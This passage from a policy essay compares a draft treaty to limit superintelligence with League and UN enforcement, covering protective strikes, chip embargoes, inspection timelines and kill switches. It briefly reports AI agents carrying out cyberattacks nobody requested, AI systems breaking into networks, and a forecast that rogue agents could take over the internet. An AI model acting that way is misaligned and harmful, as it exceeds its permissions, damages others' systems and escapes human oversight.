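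The founders of the UN made much the same bargain when they accepted the veto to keep the great powers in. But the AI draft, unlike the Charter, includes a way to act when the council is blocked.

### What Article XII permits

Article XII covers "Protective Actions". A member with credible evidence that any state is trying to build or deploy superintelligence in breach of the limits "may" take necessary and proportionate measures to prevent it, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. These measures are a last resort, and except in an emergency, the member should first try steps such as trade and financial restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The member does not need the Executive Council's permission to act.

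A state that acts must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or use the treaty as an excuse to overthrow a government. The other members promise not to treat a measured action as aggression and not to retaliate. The Council reviews each action afterwards. The earlier *Article XII* also required the Council to report its findings to a yearly conference of all the members, which the later text replaces with a review meeting every three years.

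Article 16 of the League Covenant required every member to cut off trade with an offender immediately. Under Article XII of the AI agreement, members "may" act but don't have to, so they could all wait for someone else to act without breaking the treaty. Article I adds a weak duty to assist "or not impede" reasonable measures against states outside the agreement. A government can meet that duty by not interfering, which is all that Stimson offered the League in November 1931.

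The draft is much firmer about supplies. Members must generally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any state outside the agreement. This duty applies from the start and needs no verdict, so a state that never joined would face a standing embargo, while a member that cheated would face whatever the Council could agree on or individual members chose to do.

There is a reasonable case for permitting states to act rather than obliging them to. Hardly anyone would believe a promise by fifty governments to attack a nuclear power's data centres, and League members showed how quickly states can reinterpret an unwelcome duty to avoid carrying it out. Permission also makes states less likely to hold back for fear that friendly governments will condemn them. But it would have done little to reassure the British Cabinet in 1935, which feared fighting Italy alone. Article XII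 doesn't promise help to a state that acts if the target retaliates, whereas the League's Article 16 at least obliged members to support one another.

The promise not to retaliate is also least reliable when it is most needed, after a state's data centre has been bombed. A government that has broken the limits may well break this promise too, and a state outside the treaty never made it. The draft justifies early action as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one in any ordinary sense. Members could agree not to complain about one another's strikes, but they could not sign away the rights of non-members, and under Article 103 the Charter takes priority over other treaties.

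### Deterrence without a promise

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence rather than a treaty of this kind. It argues that a state that saw a rival close to dominating the world through AI would sabotage the rival's project rather than accept that outcome, and that this threat should make the rival hold back. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible measures range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, ultimately, strikes on data centres.

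Letting each state act alone against a rival's AI project avoids much of the free-riding problem, because the state that feels most threatened has its own reason to act and does not have to persuade fifty others. No great power can veto the action, either. But states acting alone have no common way of checking the facts. A government could attack a harmless data centre by mistake, or invent a threat, as Japanese officers did at Mukden. Only a few states have the means to sabotage a well-defended project, so the rest would have to rely on them. AI progress may also come in many small steps, with no obvious moment for a rival to strike.

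A proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence would add a body that controls computing power. This could let states stop a project without attacking it, but they would again have to decide who could vote and whether an accused state could block the decision.

The table compares the plans with the two older systems.

| Plan | Who decides there is a breach | What other states must do | What they may do |
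|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant, Article 16 | Each member | Cut off trade and finance at once | Send forces the Council recommends |
| UN Charter, Chapter VII | Security Council, subject to the veto | Carry out its decisions | Volunteer forces it authorises |
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China together, or any member acting alone | Refuse chips to non-members and not impede action against them | Impose sanctions, sabotage projects, use force |
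| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Each rival state | Nothing | Sabotage projects |

### What governments and companies have pledged

Governments and AI companies made several pledges between September and early December 2026. None of them obliges anyone to punish a violator.

The Paris Call of 9 November is the most detailed plan. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries that signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States and China did not sign. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories promised to develop a common framework for testing advanced models and to share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to build shutdown mechanisms into their own models. The governments agreed only to explore "whether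 a cooperation mechanism would help" with joint responses to incidents.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth. CeSIA is plainly right about enforcement, since there is no penalty for anyone, signatory or not. Common tests could still be useful later, because they would make it harder for governments to disagree about what a model can do.

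In September the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a shorter appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The power to convene states resembles Article 11 of the League Covenant, under which any member could have the League Council summoned. The appeal leaves open what the states would do once they had met. None of the Security Council's five permanent members was among the 20 countries.

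After President Xi visited Washington in September, the White House said that a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which could help either government tell an accident from an attack. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details. Neither government has promised to act against a third country that builds AI they both fear, let alone to accept a penalty itself.

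Trump also signed an accord with six AI companies at the end of September. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Kanchwala (2026) adds in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, but his appeal has no legal force either.

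In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes slowing AI development in three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to co-ordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes the third step as the United States co-ordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. He does not explain in his outline of this step who would act if either country broke an agreement.

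The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let members buy chips under supervision as a reward for joining, whereas Amodei would keep withholding chips from China while asking for its co-operation. Withholding them may protect the American lead, but it gives China less to lose by refusing.

### Would the facts be clearer than at Mukden?

Even at Mukden, where the facts were fairly clear within days, governments found reasons to wait. A breach of AI limits could be much harder to see than an invasion, which has thousands of witnesses, because a training run takes place inside a guarded building and may look from outside like any other heavy use of computers. The government responsible could claim that it was only running existing models, or that several separate runs should not count as one. Forbidden research would be even harder to detect, because a new approach might need only a few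 researchers and ordinary machines.

There is a good argument that breaches of AI limits will be easier to judge than acts of aggression. The draft sets numerical limits, so nobody has to define aggression or decide who fired first. Inspectors would already be at the declared sites, where they could measure power use, film the equipment and rerun a sample of the computing work to check whether the operator had described it honestly. They would have records from before the dispute began, whereas Lord Lytton's commission had to reconstruct events in Manchuria months afterwards.

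All this applies to sites that a government has declared. For hidden sites, the draft relies on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Intelligence agencies can be wrong, and they often cannot publish their evidence without exposing their sources. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because of intelligence about weapons that did not exist. If a treaty let any member act on "credible evidence", other governments would have the same reason to doubt that evidence, and those that wanted to stay out could use the doubt as an excuse.

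### Chips and oil

American oil could have defeated a League embargo on Italy in 1935, since even small firms could hire tankers to ship it. Advanced AI chips come from far fewer places, and no small firm can build a factory to make them. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs most of these chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the specialized memory the chips need.

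This is the best evidence that an embargo on an AI defector could be tighter than the one on Italy, and more like the closure of Iraq's oil pipelines by Turkey and Saudi Arabia in 1990. But the bottleneck may not last, because China is building its own supply chain and already makes some notable AI chips. Delay weakens the embargo here, just as it let Rhodesia's sellers find new routes.

Chips also differ from oil in that they last, which helps the defector. Italy burned its oil and would have run short within months of an embargo, but a chip normally stays in use for several years. A chip embargo would therefore stop a country from expanding its computing power but would not soon stop it from using the chips it has. It would work best against a state with few chips and worst against the United States or China. A defector could also rent computing power abroad, which is why the draft would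 monitor data centres in member states as well as chip sales.

Even a complete embargo on outsiders would not restrain the suppliers themselves. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory restrain the United States by refusing to supply it. But Taiwan relies on American support against China, and might be as reluctant to penalise its protector as Austria was to penalise Italy in 1935.

### How much time enforcers would have

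The League's experts thought that even an oil embargo joined by every supplier would take three months or more to have its full effect. A training run can pass the draft's limit much faster. Suppose Ardia has 10,000 H100 chips, each rated at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and runs them at half that speed:

10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5) ≈ 202,000 seconds, or about 56 hours

If another member complained as soon as the run began, Ardia would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself on the fifth day, but the run could pass the computation limit well before then. The same run would take four years on 16 chips, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored. Enforcing the limit on computation therefore depends on the limits on chips.

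Passing the limit would not give Ardia a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues deliberately set it low because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous. A run 100 times the limit would take Ardia's 10,000 chips almost eight months, long enough for other states to notice and respond. With 100,000 chips, it would take a little over three weeks. The low limit gives enforcers warning, but less of it if the defector has already gathered more chips.

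Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that a group of badly behaved AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. His company competes in this field, and such forecasts are uncertain. But if he is roughly right, and the danger is only six months away, a delay like the six weeks League members took to bring their trade bans into force would use up nearly a quarter of the six months.

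Late enforcement of AI limits may also achieve less than late enforcement did in the past. Sanctions could help end white rule in Rhodesia even after fourteen years because that aim was still attainable. A developer can copy a finished AI model to other machines within hours, and sanctions imposed after that would punish the state that broke the limits without eliminating the model.

Enforcers do, however, have faster tools than the League had. They could cut the power to a data centre, disable its chips remotely if the makers had built in a way to do so, or sabotage its software. A data centre is large, fixed and easy to find once someone knows to look. But these tools are either controlled by the defector or count as attacks. The draft lets members skip economic pressure in an emergency, and almost any serious AI breach might look like an emergency. Short warning times therefore push governments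 towards the most dangerous measures first, which makes Betts's warning about turning small wars into large ones more relevant here than in any of the earlier cases.

### When the violator is a needed enforcer

If a smaller state broke the limits, the United States and China could act together, and few other states would resist. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by both could attract nearly every other country or put enough pressure on the rest. The Kuwait case gives this some support, since almost every government complied once no permanent member objected.

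The United States and China lead the world in AI and are the most likely to build a superintelligence first. The draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused without wider enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Enforcement therefore depends most on the states it may have to restrain. Russia's veto over Ukraine exposed the same defect in the UN Security Council.

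Article XII lets a member act without the Council, so a veto would not make action unlawful among the members. But a much weaker state, or a coalition of weaker states, would still face a nuclear power, and that risk has kept Ukraine's supporters from sending troops.

Supporters of an agreement between China and the United States can answer that neither would need the rest of the world to enforce it. American and Soviet leaders limited their nuclear missiles under treaties that each side checked for itself, and each knew that if it cheated, the other could resume building. China and the United States might watch each other's data centres in the same way. The threat to resume is credible because a side that had been cheated would want to resume anyway.

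That threat suits a contest in which neither side can win quickly. In 2019 the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, citing Russian violations, and both countries still had enough weapons to deter each other. If one side gained a decisive secret lead of a few months in AI, the other could not restore the balance by starting again. Every other country would also be back in the race the agreement was meant to prevent. The case for relying on the two rivals therefore depends on whether inspectors can detect cheating before secret research produces a sudden advance.

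### Uneven costs and a danger to everyone

Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead in AI and hurt industry and financial markets. Chip-making countries would lose sales. A country with no AI industry would give up much less, although it might wait longer for new medicines and other benefits. The states that matter most to enforcement could have the most to lose from it, as South Africa did with the sanctions on Rhodesia.

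The main argument that AI is different is that superintelligence could threaten everyone. Few League members felt endangered by the loss of Manchuria, but if a badly designed system in one country could kill people in all of them, no government could treat a breach as a distant quarrel. Joint action would then be more like a wartime coalition than like collective security. Members of such a coalition fight for their own survival and accept enormous losses. A state with only a 1 percent chance of deciding whether the action succeeds should still join if success is worth more than 100 times what it would lose by joining, and survival could easily meet that test.

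The argument works only for governments that believe the threat is real. According to the draft itself, neither Washington nor Beijing was concerned enough in 2025 to halt development. The draft cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, assuming that AI came to outperform humans at everything.

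Governments can agree about the risk and still disagree about what to do. Amodei takes the danger seriously, but he thinks that pausing development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A government that shares this view may see its own superintelligence as protection against a rival's. The Abyssinian crisis of 1935 was different, because British leaders did not think that Britain would be safer if it conquered Abyssinia before Italy did.

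The wartime coalition against Germany and Japan also offers limited encouragement, because the Soviet Union and the United States joined it only after they were attacked. Both governments had seen the danger growing for years, but the Soviet Union had a non-aggression pact with Germany until the Germans invaded in June 1941, and the United States stayed out of the war until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. If governments wait for an AI disaster to convince them to act together, that disaster may be too large to recover from.

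A smaller incident might persuade them in time. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. It hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei gives it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. The leaders who signed the September appeal also cited AI systems that had broken into real-world networks. So far such incidents have led to statements and voluntary commitments, but have not led any government to accept a duty to act against another.

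Even governments that fully believed in the danger might free-ride, each preferring that another bomb the data centre and face the response.

### Deciding before the breach

AI agreements could borrow the idea behind Iran's snapback by penalizing a violator unless governments act to prevent it. The draft has one rule of this kind. If its technical body concludes that monitoring can no longer show how a group of chips is being used, the owner must switch the chips off until monitoring can show this again, even if nobody has proved a breach. But the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so the rule would be least reliable against them.

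Scher and colleagues mention two stronger measures that they left out of their main text. Makers could build new chips with locks that would stop them working if any one of several countries withheld its regular approval. Or the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that let either permanently shut down the other's. A reluctant state would only have to refuse to renew a licence, whereas in 1935 it had to pass a law or send a ship.

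These devices have serious drawbacks. Existing chips have no such locks, and the authors think owners could probably get round locks built with current technology. A switch that can stop a forbidden training run can also stop bank and hospital computers, and a rival might use it in an unrelated dispute. Governments would be right to worry about this, which may be why the devices are unlikely to be accepted soon, even though they would neatly solve the enforcement problem.

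A more modest version would fix a timetable of penalties in advance and tie it to an event that is hard to dispute. Refusing to admit inspectors is a better trigger than intending to build superintelligence. The Geneva Protocol of 1924 took a similar approach to identifying an aggressor. The AI draft already requires access to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's call, but it attaches no automatic penalty to a refusal. Members could agree, for example, to stop chip deliveries on the first day of a refusal and rented computing power on the third. As with Iran's snapback, the target's friends may still deny that the trigger was valid, so the timetable would need suppliers that had already written it into their own laws.

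### A few states with the right leverage

The pivotal states in a chip embargo would include the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, where most of the essential companies are. They could agree on common export rules without waiting for a world treaty, and could act against a smaller state that broke the limits even if most other countries did nothing.

They could not restrain the United States, and China would see an agreement among them as an alliance against it. Including China would remove that objection, but China would have a veto if the group worked by consensus. No membership avoids both problems, so the practical choice is between a group that can act against China or smaller states and one that can act only against smaller states but is more likely to win Chinese co-operation.

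Taiwan poses a further difficulty because China claims it and most governments do not recognise it as a state. The draft suggests following the example of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Taiwan is not a party to it but accepts nuclear inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Small groups also make bargains at other countries' expense, as Britain and France tried to do in the Hoare–Laval plan. Under the AI draft, Washington and Beijing could raise the training limit for everyone if it suited them both. A larger council with majority voting, as in the earlier version, would give others some protection but would make the two powers less likely to join. One compromise would let the two powers tighten the limits on their own but require wider consent to relax them.

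### Compensation and standing inspectors

An AI agreement could improve on the League's vague promise of mutual support by setting in advance the share of lost chip sales that members would reimburse, and by collecting the money before any breach. The draft makes the Council's members pay the organisation's running costs but sets up no fund for losses. Its main reward for membership is continued access to supervised chips, which a state would lose by leaving. Before withdrawing, a member would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable its large groups of chips.

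That reward should appeal to countries that need foreign chips. Money could help keep chip-making countries committed, since their losses are fairly easy to count. Neither would do much to persuade the United States or China, which would be giving up a possible lead in a technology that each regards as vital. Confidence that the other was giving up the same thing could persuade them.

That confidence depends on inspection, where AI enforcement could have the permanent capacity that the Security Council never obtained. Inspectors and engineers are cheaper and less threatening than armies. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 sensors and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear sites worldwide. Anthropic has begun working with embedded outside evaluators, and the Paris Call's common tests could help train more people for the job.

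Inspectors would need routine access, even when no one suspected a breach, and the power to report directly to every member. Under the draft, they would still need permission from the United States and China to visit a suspected site, and they could not make anyone act on their findings.
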